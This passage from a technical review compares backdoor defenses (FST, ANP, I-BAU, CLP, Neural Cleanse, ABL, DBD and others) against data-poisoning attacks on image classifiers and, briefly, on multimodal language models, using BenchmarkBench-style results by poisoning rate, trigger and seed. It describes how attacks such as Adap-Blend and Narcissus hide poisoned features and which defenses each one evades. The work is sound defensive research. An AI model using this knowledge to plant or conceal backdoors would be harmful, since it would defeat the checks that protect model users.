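where w₀ holds the last layer's original, compromised weights, w the new ones, and ⟨w, w₀⟩ is their inner product. Because the two have equal length, the inner product equals ‖w₀‖² times the cosine of the angle between them. A random w starts at roughly a right angle to w₀, where the cosine is about zero, and the penalty turns it further away. To keep classifying clean pictures correctly, the extractor must then move their features to match. The tuning pictures contain no triggers, so nothing moves the triggered pictures' features along with the airplanes'.

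The length constraint is necessary because the inner product could otherwise fall without limit as w grew, and the penalty would outweigh the classification loss. The constraint also speeds up tuning. FST needs ten epochs on CIFAR-10, or about 80 weight updates with 1,000 clean images in batches of 128.

Min and colleagues compared FST with six other defenses against BadNets, Blended, WaNet, SSBA, SIG and LC. Two of them haven't come up yet. FT+SAM is their simplified version of Zhu and colleagues' FT-SAM, which seeks weights where small changes barely affect the loss. Natural gradient fine-tuning (NGF) pursues a similar goal with a different update rule. Averaging their CIFAR-10 results over the six attacks gives these ASRs, in percent:

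| Defense | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 98.8 | 89.9 | 75.5 |
| FST | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| ANP | 2.4 | 1.8 | 20.2 |
| FT+SAM | 11.5 | 14.5 | 36.9 |
| NGF | 13.0 | 14.3 | 15.4 |
| FE-tuning | 14.1 | 14.2 | 7.2 |
| I-BAU | 30.1 | 10.2 | 24.7 |
| FT-init | 40.2 | 40.4 | 50.3 |

FST comes first at all three rates and the others change places behind it. FT+SAM is third at 5% and sixth at 0.5%, while FE-tuning rises from fifth to second. Kendall's τ between the rankings at 5% and 0.5% is 0.43. ANP's fall to fourth is due to one attack, LC, which kept an ASR of 98.17%. Over the other five attacks ANP averages 4.6%. (Min and colleagues print an overall average of 54.46% for I-BAU, but their individual results average 21.3%, so their claimed lead over it is too large.)

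FST also works at high poisoning rates, keeping the ASR on CIFAR-10 at or below 3.33% against BadNets, Blended, WaNet and SSBA at 10%, 20% and 30%. At a 0.3% rate, it lowered the ASR of Adaptive-Blend, an attack designed to keep poisoned features close to clean ones, from 83.03% to 1.37%. With only 50 clean images, the overall ASR stayed below 2%.

Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 93% at each of the three low rates, roughly one point below the undefended model. Accuracy falls more on larger pretrained models. On Tiny ImageNet with a Swin transformer, FST reduced mean clean accuracy from 85.22% to 79.67%. FT-init did almost as well there, with a mean ASR of 1.90% compared with 0.19% for FST, and its accuracy was slightly higher. The extra penalty in FST therefore helps much less on that model than on a ResNet-18.

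Those transformer results are also an exception to the claim that low poisoning rates are harder to defend against. After FT-init, the BadNets attack on Tiny ImageNet had an attack success rate (ASR) of 15.21% at a 5% poisoning rate, 1.24% at 1% and 0.03% at 0.5%. With NGF, the ASR also fell as the poisoning rate decreased, from 55.39% to 27.02%. The undefended ASR was above 99.9% throughout, so a weaker attack can't explain the improvement. Low poisoning rates may tangle features only in networks trained from scratch on the poisoned data.

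### Why the two studies disagree about fine-tuning

According to Min and colleagues, plain fine-tuning defeats Blended at 10% and fails against BadNets at 5%. BackdoorBench has it the other way round, with an ASR of 96.11% for Blended at 10% and 4.49% for BadNets at 5%. Both studies used CIFAR-10 and similar networks, and Min and colleagues even generated their attacks with BackdoorBench's code. The settings nevertheless differ in several ways:

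| Setting | Wu and colleagues | Min and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | PreAct-ResNet18 | ResNet-18 |
| Clean tuning pictures | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| Pictures already used to train the poisoned model | Apparently yes | No |
| Learning rate for FT | Not listed | 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 |
| Epochs for FT | 100 | Not stated (100 for FE-tuning and FT-init) |
| Batch size | 256 | 128 |
| BadNets trigger | White square | Checkerboard |

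The third row is an inference. A model that scores 93.29% on test pictures but 99% on its tuning pictures has almost certainly already trained on most of the tuning pictures. Min and colleagues set their tuning pictures aside before poisoning, so their models should have scored about the same on these as on test pictures, around 94%. That would have left more error for fine-tuning to correct, which tends to change the weights more.

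The drop in clean accuracy gives a rough idea of how far fine-tuning moved the weights. At poisoning rates of 0.5% and 1%, fine-tuning lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points for BadNets, Blended, SSBA and LC in BackdoorBench, and by 1.5 to 2.4 points in Min and colleagues' tests. Min and colleagues' tuning evidently changed the weights more, despite using fewer images. It also removed more of the backdoor for two of the attacks. For example, the attack success rate of SSBA at 1% poisoning fell from 79.54% to 30.16%, compared with 73.44% to 61.32% in BackdoorBench. Larger weight changes could also explain why fine-tuning removed Blended at 10% poisoning in one study but not in the other.

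That can't explain the BadNets results, where the gentler tuning did better. The two studies used different BadNets triggers. With 500 poisoned pictures, BackdoorBench's white square succeeded 74.73% of the time and Min and colleagues' checkerboard 100%. Ordinary photographs can also have a white corner, such as one of a truck against a pale sky. If the tuning set includes such a picture, correctly labeled "truck", it directly contradicts the backdoor. A small checkerboard almost never occurs by accident, so clean pictures don't affect that backdoor.

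Neither study tried the other's recipe on its own poisoned models. Until someone does, a statement such as "fine-tuning fails below 5%" holds only for a particular learning rate, tuning set and trigger. BackdoorBench's fit explanation doesn't account for Min and colleagues' results either, because clean accuracy on their BadNets models was 94.09% at a 5% poisoning rate and 93.11% at 10%, too small a change to turn failure into success by itself.

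The same fine-tuning settings can also be too weak for one network and badly damage another. Wu and colleagues' settings left an ASR of 96.11% on PreAct-ResNet18. On a vision transformer poisoned with Blended at 10%, they reduced the ASR from 99.72% to 7.24%, but clean accuracy fell from 96.47% to 41.36%. Min and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth when they ran FST on transformers.

In BackdoorBench, fine-tuning against BadNets at a 10% poisoning rate lowers clean accuracy by 1.4 points and leaves an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.48%. Fine-pruning barely lowers clean accuracy but leaves an ASR of 57.13%. Fine-pruning also includes a fine-tuning step, so a likely reason for the difference is that this step changed the pruned model less than fine-tuning alone changed the unpruned one.

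### ANP looks for sensitive neurons

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) doesn't wait for the backdoor to fade. It rests on an observation about backdoored networks: if someone perturbs the neurons' weights slightly in the most damaging direction, the neurons that carry the backdoor react most. ANP gives each neuron a mask value between 0 and 1 and alternates two steps on clean pictures. The first finds the perturbation, of up to 40% of each neuron's weights in BackdoorBench, that raises the loss most. The second adjusts the masks to lower

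0.2 · (loss without the perturbation) + 0.8 · (loss with the perturbation).

Sensitive neurons end up with low mask values, and ANP deletes them.

This works across rates because the search depends on how the finished model behaves, so it doesn't require the model to fit the tuning pictures poorly or the poisoned features to form a separate cluster. Wu and colleagues argue that a high rate even helps, because a more pronounced backdoor is easier to locate. Against SIG, ANP pruned 328 neurons at a 5% rate and 466 at 10%. When Wu and colleagues plotted the pruned models' features, the poisoned pictures still formed a group at 5% but had dispersed at 10%. The difference hardly mattered in this example, since the ASR was 0.21% at 5% and 0.01% at 10%.

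It matters more at low rates, where ANP's good average hides a steady decline against one attack. These are its ASRs against Blended, with the share of triggered pictures classified correctly, in percent:

| Poisoning rate | ASR, no defense | ASR after ANP | R-Acc after ANP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.92 | 2.19 | 61.17 |
| 5% | 99.61 | 11.98 | 58.50 |
| 1% | 94.88 | 37.01 | 40.68 |
| 0.5% | 93.30 | 53.54 | 36.19 |

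Without a defense, the attack is strong throughout, so the defense itself has weakened. At the 0.5% rate, Blended alone accounts for more than half of ANP's mean ASR of 11.5%. The mean stays low because most of the other attacks are much weaker at that rate. Together with ANP's failure against LC in Min and colleagues' tests, this suggests that ANP's main weakness is attacks that stay strong with few poisoned images.

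ANP achieves low ASRs but reduces clean accuracy by about five points on average in BackdoorBench. The neurons it prunes also help classify clean inputs, and it has no later training step to recover the lost accuracy. Against LC at 10%, fine-tuning raises accuracy to 90.83%, while ANP lowers it to 82.16%. Part of the loss comes from how BackdoorBench sets the number of neurons to prune, which allows accuracy to fall by up to a tenth of its original value. Min and colleagues set the number differently, and the mean loss in their experiments was 3.4 points.

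Against SIG at a 10% poisoning rate, ANP leaves an ASR of 0.01%, but the model classifies only 48.80% of triggered images correctly, compared with 69.74% after fine-tuning. ANP therefore suits a defender who mainly wants to stop the attacker in this case, but not one who needs usable predictions on triggered images.

### I-BAU builds a substitute trigger

I-BAU, short for implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning, also searches, but for a pattern in the picture instead of neurons in the network. It solves a nested problem:

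minimize over the weights, the maximum over small patterns δ, of the average loss on (x + δ, correct label).

The inner step searches for one faint pattern that makes the model misclassify as many clean pictures as possible. In a backdoored model, a pattern resembling the trigger should do this very well. The outer step trains the model to label pictures correctly even with the pattern added. Unlike the tuning pictures in plain FT, these pictures carry something close to the trigger, so the updates act on the backdoor directly. The method is called "implicit" because of how it accounts for the worst pattern changing as the weights change.

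The poisoning rate affects I-BAU only through the model, as it does for ANP. Wu and colleagues report that I-BAU did relatively well at all five rates, except against a few attacks, and give the same reason as for ANP, that a pronounced backdoor is easier to find. I-BAU is also stable in Abad and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results, with a mean ASR of about 25% at every rate, but its clean accuracy is only about 39%.

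Min and colleagues' results vary much more. I-BAU left SIG at 84.97% at a 5% rate, 18.33% at 1% and 37.80% at 0.5%, which a simple effect of the rate can't explain. On CIFAR-100 with a Swin transformer, it left BadNets above 92% at all three rates tested. I-BAU succeeds when its inner search happens to find something like the real trigger, which seems to depend on the attack and the network at least as much as on the rate.

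### Why CLP weakens as the rate rises

Channel Lipschitzness-based pruning (CLP) needs only the model's weights, not pictures. It uses them to calculate an upper limit on how strongly each channel (a group of neurons that detects one pattern across the picture) can react to a change in its input. A trigger changes only a little of the picture but has to change the prediction completely, so the channels that carry it should have unusually high limits. CLP deletes the channels whose limits are outliers in their layer.

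In BackdoorBench, its ASR usually rises with the poisoning rate, the opposite of ANP's trend. Wu and colleagues suggest that a higher rate involves more neurons in the backdoor, which makes it harder to delete most of them while keeping the model accurate.

An outlier test has a further difficulty with numerous targets. Suppose that a share q of a layer's channels carries the backdoor, that all of these have limits higher than the others by an amount s, and that the others are equal. The layer's mean is then q·s above the ordinary channels and its standard deviation is s√(q(1 − q)). Each backdoor channel lies

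(1 − q)s / (s√(q(1 − q))) = √((1 − q)/q)

standard deviations above the mean. That is 9.9 if 1% of the channels carry the backdoor, 4.4 at 5%, 3.0 at 10% and 2.0 at 20%. With a cut-off of three standard deviations, CLP would catch every backdoor channel in the second case and none in the last, however sensitive those channels are. Real channels vary, so the limit isn't this sharp, but the backdoor channels do hide one another as their number grows. Spectral signatures has a similar problem with poisoned pictures.

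Wu and colleagues attribute both ANP's improvement and CLP's decline to higher poisoning rates involving more neurons. These explanations are compatible because ANP tests how neurons respond to clean images and can prune hundreds of them, while CLP can only prune neurons that look exceptional.

### Neural cleanse repairs only what it detects

Neural cleanse (NC) first tests whether the model has a backdoor. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign any picture to that class. Making a clean model classify trucks and frogs as airplanes takes a large patch, but nine pixels are enough in a model with the white-square backdoor. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the rest, NC flags the model as backdoored and uses that patch as its estimate of the trigger.

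If NC's detector finds something suspicious, NC pastes the estimated trigger on a fifth of the clean images, keeps their correct labels, and fine-tunes the model on the resulting set. If the detector finds nothing, NC returns the model unchanged, without even ordinary fine-tuning.

BackdoorBench's tables show which cases those are, because clean accuracy and ASR then match the undefended values to within a few hundredths of a point:

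| Poisoning rate | Repaired | Left alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | BadNets, LC, LF, SSBA, Input-aware, WaNet | Blended, SIG |
| 5% | BadNets, LC, SSBA | Blended, SIG, LF, Input-aware, WaNet |
| 1% | BadNets, Blended, LC, SSBA | SIG, LF, Input-aware, WaNet |
| 0.5% | BadNets, Blended, LC | SIG, LF, SSBA, Input-aware, WaNet |

When NC's repair runs, it leaves an ASR below 8%, except against Blended, where ASR remains 65.91% at a 1% poisoning rate and 60.71% at 0.5%, presumably because a small patch poorly approximates a trigger that covers the whole image. Otherwise, the poisoning rate barely affects how well the repair works. NC's mean ASR rises from 27.1% at a 10% poisoning rate to 59.5% at 5% because the detector misses three more attacks.

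Almost no individual result is therefore close to the mean of 59.5%. The mean is roughly the share of attacks that NC misses, five out of eight, multiplied by their undefended ASR. When Wu and colleagues repeated the runs with five random seeds, NC also recognized a backdoored model in some runs but not others, which made the final ASR swing.

If NC finds no backdoor, a defender could still fine-tune the model as a precaution. Against SIG at a 10% poisoning rate, NC leaves the model unchanged, with an attack success rate of 98.27%, while plain fine-tuning lowers it to 2.37%. Against WaNet at 5%, the attack success rate is 85.50% with NC and 31.32% with fine-tuning.

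### Newer methods tested at several rates

Three papers from 2026 report results by poisoning rate, and in all three the defenses' performance barely changes with the rate. However, the papers mostly test high rates, and the defense failures that Min and colleagues reported occurred at low ones.

DiSP, from *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026), repairs models that take images and text as input and generate answers by gradual refinement instead of word by word. It fine-tunes the model on purified versions of the training samples, which can still contain the trigger but no longer show the attacker's behavior. In tests on LLaDA-V with an attack that inserts content into the answers, DiSP kept the attack success rate (ASR) below 3% at poisoning rates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. With no defense or a competing defense, the ASR generally rose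 with the poisoning rate. At 10%, simple pruning did nearly as well as DiSP.

A higher poisoning rate may help DiSP because more poisoned samples also mean more purified examples in which the trigger leads to a normal answer. Plain fine-tuning has no such examples at any poisoning rate. But DiSP needs the suspect training data, which someone who has only downloaded a model won't have.

HARVEY also needs that data, but it is closer to a separation defense because it first isolates the poisoned samples. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) reports that HARVEY preserves clean accuracy at poisoning rates below 10%. At 20%, clean accuracy fell slightly, to between 89.56% and 92.13% for BadNets, Blended, Input-aware and WaNet, while ASR was between 0.06% and 1.64%. A ranking by ASR alone would not show this drop in accuracy at high rates.

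CleanSight runs while the model is in use and does not change its weights. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) traces the backdoor in these models to an abnormal shift of attention between the picture and the text, and CleanSight looks for that shift in each input. It was tested on LLaVA-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. At a 50% poisoning rate, three attacks succeeded at least 98.8% of the time without a defense and never with CleanSight. At 10%, the attacks succeeded 98.8%, 92.6% and 37.1% of the time without a defense, and CleanSight reduced these rates to about zero. It caught every triggered input and wrongly flagged 1% to 5% of clean ones. At 0.1%, the attacks never worked even without a defense, so results at that rate can't show whether CleanSight is effective.

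## How the type of trigger changes the order

Changing the attack at a fixed 10% poisoning rate reorders the defenses slightly more than halving the rate does. Among seven defenses, ABL has the lowest attack success rate (ASR) against seven of BackdoorBench's eight attacks and the highest against the eighth.

### Seven defenses against eight triggers

Wu and colleagues measured these ASRs on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18 at a 10% poisoning rate, in percent:

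| Attack | No defense | FT | FP | NAD | NC | ANP | ABL | DBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.0 | 1.5 | 57.1 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Blended | 99.9 | 96.1 | 99.3 | 97.7 | 99.9 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 100.0 |
| LC | 99.9 | 11.3 | 0.4 | 11.3 | 7.0 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SIG | 98.3 | 2.4 | 26.2 | 10.7 | 98.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| LF | 99.3 | 78.4 | 99.0 | 47.8 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 99.7 |
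| SSBA | 97.9 | 74.8 | 83.5 | 77.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 99.5 |
| Input-aware | 98.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 90.2 | 8.5 |
| WaNet | 89.7 | 17.1 | 1.1 | 23.0 | 7.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 6.6 |

All eight attacks are strong without a defense, so differences in attack strength explain little of the change in order. Every attack still has an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 86% against activation clustering and spectral signatures, which the table omits.

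Many reversals are too large to attribute to chance. NC beats fine-tuning by 77 points against LF but loses to it by 96 points against SIG. Nine of the 21 possible pairs of defenses reverse this way, with each defense ahead by more than 50 points against at least one attack. ANP is in none of those pairs because its ASR never exceeds 5%.

The mean Kendall's τ between the rankings for each pair of attacks is 0.28 at both the 10% and 5% poisoning rates. Rankings agree more when the attack stays fixed and the rate drops from 10% to 5%, with a mean τ of 0.38. Some of the disagreement hardly matters, such as the order of the five defenses that leave Blended above 96%. Input-aware has a negative τ against each of the other seven attacks, mostly because ABL falls from first place to last.

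### What each defense needs from the trigger

NC reduces the attack success rate to 0.6% for SSBA but leaves it at 99.9% for Blended. Trigger size alone doesn't explain the difference. NC searches for a small trigger, and it misses Blended's trigger and SIG's ripple, which both cover the whole picture. But it removes SSBA and LF, even though SSBA's noise and LF's smooth pattern are just as widespread.

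NC's search can succeed if any small pattern activates the backdoor, even one the attacker never used. Wu and colleagues found that backdoors often respond to triggers other than the one used in training. For example, a model poisoned with one hidden SSBA string is likely to respond to many other strings of the same length. NC may therefore be able to find a small substitute trigger, though Wu and colleagues didn't test this.

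ABL needs the model to learn the trigger quickly, which Input-aware's changing triggers probably make hard. SSBA's noise also varies between pictures, but ABL removes SSBA completely at this rate. SSBA uses one encoder to hide the same string in every poisoned picture, so the noise patterns may have enough in common for the model to learn them quickly.

DBD works only if the poisoned images don't form their own cluster in feature space, so that their labels look wrong. Of the two clean-label attacks, only LC seems to meet this condition, and DBD removes LC but leaves SIG at 100%.

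If these explanations depended only on the trigger, the results should be similar on other networks. These are the ASRs at the same 10% rate, in percent:

| Defense and attack | PreAct-ResNet18 | VGG-19 | MobileNetV3-Large | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC, Blended | 99.9 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| NC, SSBA | 0.6 | 91.9 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| ABL, BadNets | 0.0 | 93.9 | 83.6 | 1.0 |
| ABL, Input-aware | 90.2 | 86.5 | 78.4 | 13.1 |
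| DBD, LC | 0.0 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DBD, SIG | 100.0 | – | 100.0 | 96.8 |

(DBD's training is unstable on this version of VGG-19.)

NC's results for Blended and SSBA swap on VGG-19, although the triggers stay the same size. The claim that "NC can't handle large triggers" therefore describes only one network's results, and NC's detection step also varies from run to run. Also on VGG-19, ABL fails against every attack except SSBA.

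DBD is much more consistent across networks. On all three, it removes LC, nearly removes WaNet, and leaves Blended, SIG, LF and SSBA above 96%. The type of trigger therefore helps predict whether DBD will work at this poisoning rate.

### The ceiling on clean-label attacks

A clean-label attack alters only pictures that already belong to the target class, so its poisoning rate can't exceed that class's share of the dataset. When the classes are equally large, the ceiling is one divided by the number of classes:

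| Dataset | Classes | Highest clean-label rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 0.5% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | about 0.1% |

A benchmark that runs every attack at 5% therefore has to leave out the clean-label ones on all but the first of these datasets. Abad and colleagues ran into this limit with Narcissus on ImageNet, where poisoning the whole target class didn't reach 0.5%, the lowest rate they used for the other attacks.

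Attacks at the same poisoning rate can affect a model differently, even when every attack can reach that rate. At 10% on CIFAR-10, SIG alters every airplane in the training set, so the model largely fails to recognize ordinary airplanes, while BadNets leaves thousands of airplanes unaltered.

This can reverse a conclusion about which kind of attack is harder to remove. Averaging Wu and colleagues' results for fine-tuning on PreAct-ResNet18 gives these ASRs, in percent:

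| Poisoning rate | Two clean-label attacks | Six dirty-label attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9 | 44.9 |
| 5% | 96.4 | 67.5 |

Clean-label attacks look easier to remove than dirty-label ones at 10%, but harder at 5%.

A fairer comparison matches attacks by their undefended ASR. At a 1% rate, four of the attacks have similar strength, and the two clean-label ones leave 90% of the target class unaltered:

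| Attack at 1% | No defense | NC | ANP | ABL | DBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 94.9 | 65.9 | 37.0 | 0.2 | 8.0 |
| LC | 90.6 | 3.7 | 10.6 | 11.8 | 6.5 |
| LF | 86.5 | 86.5 | 6.4 | 55.1 | 7.5 |
| SIG | 83.4 | 83.4 | 23.6 | 0.0 | 67.8 |

The best defense still changes with the trigger. ABL does best against Blended and SIG, NC against LC, and ANP against LF. But ABL's clean accuracy is only about 65% against Blended and SIG, and DBD's is between 70% and 79% against every attack. A defender who rules out both for low clean accuracy would choose ANP against every attack except LC, where NC leads by 7 points. Much of the trigger's effect on the ranking therefore comes from defenses that many people wouldn't deploy. ANP's 37.0% against Blended is still a poor result.

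### Attacks that hide the poisoned features

Most of the attacks so far were not aimed at a particular defense. Three others target the assumption that poisoned and clean pictures of the target class have separate features, which activation clustering and spectral signatures both rely on.

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons for this separation. The model has to respond to the trigger strongly enough to override the picture's ordinary features, and it learns the trigger as a shortcut that doesn't need those features.

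The Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch attacks weaken both effects by adding triggered pictures that keep their correct labels. The trigger alone then no longer determines the label, so the model has to combine it with the picture's other features. This also weakens the backdoor, so the attacker compensates by using fainter or partial triggers in the training data and the full trigger after training. The partial triggers vary between pictures, which scatters the poisoned features instead of forming one cluster.

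TaCT, an earlier attack, makes the trigger work only on pictures from a chosen source class, and triggered pictures from other classes keep their correct labels. This reduces the separation between poisoned and clean features less reliably. With standard data augmentation (random changes to the training pictures, such as flips), the poisoned features still form a visibly separate group.

In the experiments that introduced confusion training, Qi and colleagues tested a range of defenses against all three attacks. These are the ASRs on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, in percent, averaged over three runs:

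| Defense | Blended | Adap-Blend | TaCT | Adap-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 93.5 | 84.8 | 99.6 | 100 |
| Confusion training | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| SPECTRE | 2.4 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| ABL | 6.9 | 95.1 | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| SCAn | 7.1 | 81.6 | 98.0 | 99.6 |
| Spectral signatures | 7.3 | 41.5 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| NAD | 11.7 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 11.1 |
| Activation clustering | 31.2 | 78.7 | 98.4 | 99.8 |
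| NC | 63.2 | 82.9 | 4.0 | 33.8 |

When the attack changes from Blended to Adap-Blend, ABL falls from third place to last and NAD rises from sixth to third. The two defenses differ by only about 5 points on Blended, which is within ABL's variation between runs, but NAD leads ABL by 88 points on Adap-Blend.

Qi and colleagues explain that ABL, which doesn't analyze clusters, fails because the mixed labels make the poisoned pictures harder to fit, so the model no longer learns them faster than clean ones. NAD avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on identifying poisoned pictures, but its clean accuracy against Adap-Blend is 86.3%, compared with 94.0% for the undefended model. Feature Shift Tuning, another defense that repairs the model without sorting its training data, also worked against this attack in Min and colleagues' tests.

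The poisoning rate differs between attacks in these experiments, so differences between the columns may partly reflect the rate. Comparisons within a column don't have this problem.

The ranking of defenses against the same attack can also reverse on another dataset. On CIFAR-10, SPECTRE reduces TaCT's success rate to 1.0%, while SCAn leaves it at 98.0%. On the GTSRB traffic signs, SCAn reduces TaCT's success rate to 0.1%, while SPECTRE leaves it at 100%.

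How well an attack hides its features may also depend on the network. When Qi and colleagues plotted the features for Adap-Blend, the poisoned pictures stood out much more on a standard ResNet18, with 11.2 million parameters, than on a small ResNet20, with 270,000.

Abad and colleagues point out that attacks can be stealthy in different ways. Adap-Blend is hidden in the model's features but not in the image, while WaNet is hidden in the image but not in the features. They recommend testing defenses against attacks that cover these differences rather than adding more attacks of the same kind. Only 9 of the 183 papers they surveyed reported any results on stealthiness.

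### Results by trigger on CIFAR-100

In Abad and colleagues' own experiments, the type of trigger made little difference on MNIST. NAD and PDB left attack success rates of about 10% to 18% against BadNets, Blended and WaNet, with clean accuracy above 90%.

Trigger type mattered much more on CIFAR-100. Against simple triggers, such as a patch or an overlay, NAD and PDB lowered ASR to 1% or less and kept clean accuracy between 60% and 70%. NAD's average ASR over all attacks was still 20% to 33%, depending on the poisoning rate, so nearly all of it must come from the harder triggers.

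Narcissus, the clean-label attack, resisted most defenses. AIBD and Meta-Sift achieved low ASRs against it, but their clean accuracy was below 10%. Trap and Replace was more usable, with an ASR of about 22% and a clean accuracy of about 53%. That accuracy is still far below the roughly 80% these networks reach without a defense.

This resistance is more impressive because the Narcissus results cover only low poisoning rates, while most of the other attacks used far more poisoned images.

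Narcissus was also difficult to detect in a finished model. Abad and colleagues tested NC and two similar detectors, Unicorn and BAN, on ten poisoned models. The detectors detected successful BadNets and AdvDoor attacks on different networks but missed successful Narcissus attacks.

### Whether stopping hard attacks means stopping easy ones

A defense that does well in tests on difficult attacks can still fail on simple ones, though researchers often assume it won't. On CIFAR-100, compatibility clustering left BadNets, the oldest and simplest attack in the comparison, with an ASR of 93.8%.

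The defense's average ASR over all attacks at the four poisoning rates was about 74%, so it must have left a lower ASR against at least one supposedly harder attack than against BadNets. The ASR on a more sophisticated attack therefore can't serve as an upper bound for the ASR on BadNets. This doesn't prove the defense worked well against the harder attack, which may have been weaker to begin with.

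Fine-pruning is a clearer example, because the undefended attacks are about equally strong. On MobileNetV3-Large at a 10% poisoning rate, Wu and colleagues found that it left the attack success rate of BadNets, which uses a white square as its trigger, at 93.97%, slightly above the undefended 93.39%. It cut the rate for Blended from 98.76% to 1.46%, for LF from 96.63% to 0.60%, and for SIG from 98.70% to 0.00%. Although these three attacks now rarely produced the target class, the model still gave the correct label to fewer than 20% of the triggered pictures in each case.

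A defender can't tell whether fine-pruning will delete the neurons that respond to a trigger by knowing that the trigger is "easy" or "hard", because these labels usually describe how visible or how new it is. A test suite therefore needs old attacks as well as new ones, as Abad and colleagues also recommend.

### When the trigger and the rate interact

For ABL and DBD, knowing either the trigger or the rate isn't always enough to predict which will win. Each cell gives the ASR after ABL, then after DBD, from Wu and colleagues' tests on PreAct-ResNet18:

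| Attack | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 0.7 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 100.0 | 0.2 / 8.0 | 26.5 / 0.0 |
| SSBA | 0.0 / 99.5 | 0.1 / 11.3 | 56.3 / 1.1 | 45.3 / 7.0 |
| LF | 0.2 / 99.7 | 98.0 / 15.7 | 55.1 / 7.5 | 77.7 / 3.6 |
| Input-aware | 90.2 / 8.5 | 92.6 / 6.1 | 69.3 / 14.4 | 62.2 / 3.8 |

Against LF, ABL wins by 99 points at a 10% poisoning rate, but DBD wins by 82 at 5%. For the other three attacks, the winner is the same at both rates, with ABL ahead on Blended and SSBA and DBD ahead on Input-aware.

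The poisoning rate at which DBD takes the lead from ABL depends on the trigger. It is between 10% and 5% for LF, between 5% and 1% for SSBA, and between 1% and 0.5% for Blended. Against Input-aware, DBD leads at every rate in the table.

A plausible reason is that the two defenses work under nearly opposite conditions. ABL works when the model learns the trigger quickly from the labels, while DBD works when the network doesn't pick up the trigger without them. A conspicuous trigger and a high poisoning rate both help ABL and hurt DBD, so more of one can partly make up for less of the other. This could explain why ABL stays ahead against Blended, which has a visible overlay, with only 500 poisoned pictures, but isn't ahead against LF even with 2,500.

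The exact crossover points are uncertain because each result comes from one run and ABL is unstable at low poisoning rates. The reversal on LF is very large, though, and the ranking by clean accuracy reverses in the same direction. At 10% poisoning, ABL's model has higher clean accuracy than DBD's (81.72% against 50.98%), but at 5%, DBD's is higher (83.98% against 66.54%).

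## Seeds, tuning and accuracy baselines that also move rankings

Most of the rank reversals so far come from single training runs at default settings. With a new random seed, most results change little, but ABL and Neural Cleanse (NC) can go from success to failure. Changing one setting can do the same to fine-tuning. The baseline for measuring lost accuracy affects rankings much less, though it makes some defenses seem to lose no accuracy when they do.

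### What a new seed changes

The random seed sets a model's starting weights, among other things. When Wu and colleagues reran defenses with five seeds, the results mostly varied little, except for NC and for ABL at low poisoning rates. They did not include DBD or NAD in the reruns, so DBD's jump from last place to second is still based on one run per attack, though its failures at the 10% poisoning rate do recur on other networks.

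NC's ASR varies widely between runs because NC repairs the model only when its detector fires. If the detector fires in half the runs, and the ASR is 1% when it fires and 98% when it doesn't, the standard deviation between runs is about 49 points. Even an average of five runs then has a standard error of about 22 points.

*TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) reran eight of the benchmark's defenses on eleven BadNets models, each trained with a different seed, at a 10% poisoning rate. NC's detector missed the backdoor in three of them. It also flagged five of eleven models that had essentially no poison in their training data, so it barely distinguished the two groups. With the benchmark's single seed, NC had reduced the ASR of BadNets to 1.3%, one of the better results. Over the eleven seeds, its average defense effectiveness rating (DER) was 0.836, the lowest of the eight defenses.

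Fine-pruning's results changed in the opposite direction. It left BadNets with an ASR of 57.13% in the 2022 tables, but Xu and colleagues, using the benchmark's 2025 code, got 5% or less in all eleven runs. A lucky seed can't easily explain eleven successes, so the code or its settings probably changed.

The attack's strength also depends on the seed. In three of eleven WaNet runs, the undefended ASR was 37%, 64% and 75%, against 94% to 99% in the other eight. Clean accuracy was normal in every run. If a benchmark runs WaNet once per defense, each defense therefore has about a one in four chance of being tested on a weakly backdoored model.

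Abad and colleagues repeated one condition ten times, using BadNets on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18 at a 0.5% poisoning rate. Clean accuracy was stable for most defenses, but attack success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half. They recommend reporting the spread along with the average.

For a reversal to be convincing, defense A should beat B by more than the run-to-run spread under one condition and lose by more than the spread under the other. Running both defenses on the same poisoned models helps, because differences in attack strength then affect both. If the per-seed differences between A and B have standard deviation s over n seeds, their mean has standard error s/√n. Gaps of 80 or 90 points between two stable defenses pass this test easily, but gaps of one or two points mostly don't. With NC or ABL, confirming even a 50-point gap takes several seeds.

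### Default settings or equal tuning

Wu and colleagues did not tune every defense separately, for two reasons. Most defenses have several settings without a recommended range, so a full search would take an enormous amount of computing. A real defender also couldn't repeat the search, since the best values vary with the dataset, network and attack, and nobody has a rule for predicting them. On this view, a defense that needs careful tuning has a weakness that a ranking should show. Abad and colleagues also used default settings and consider this the only fair and realistic option, though they admit it probably made several defenses look worse than they are.

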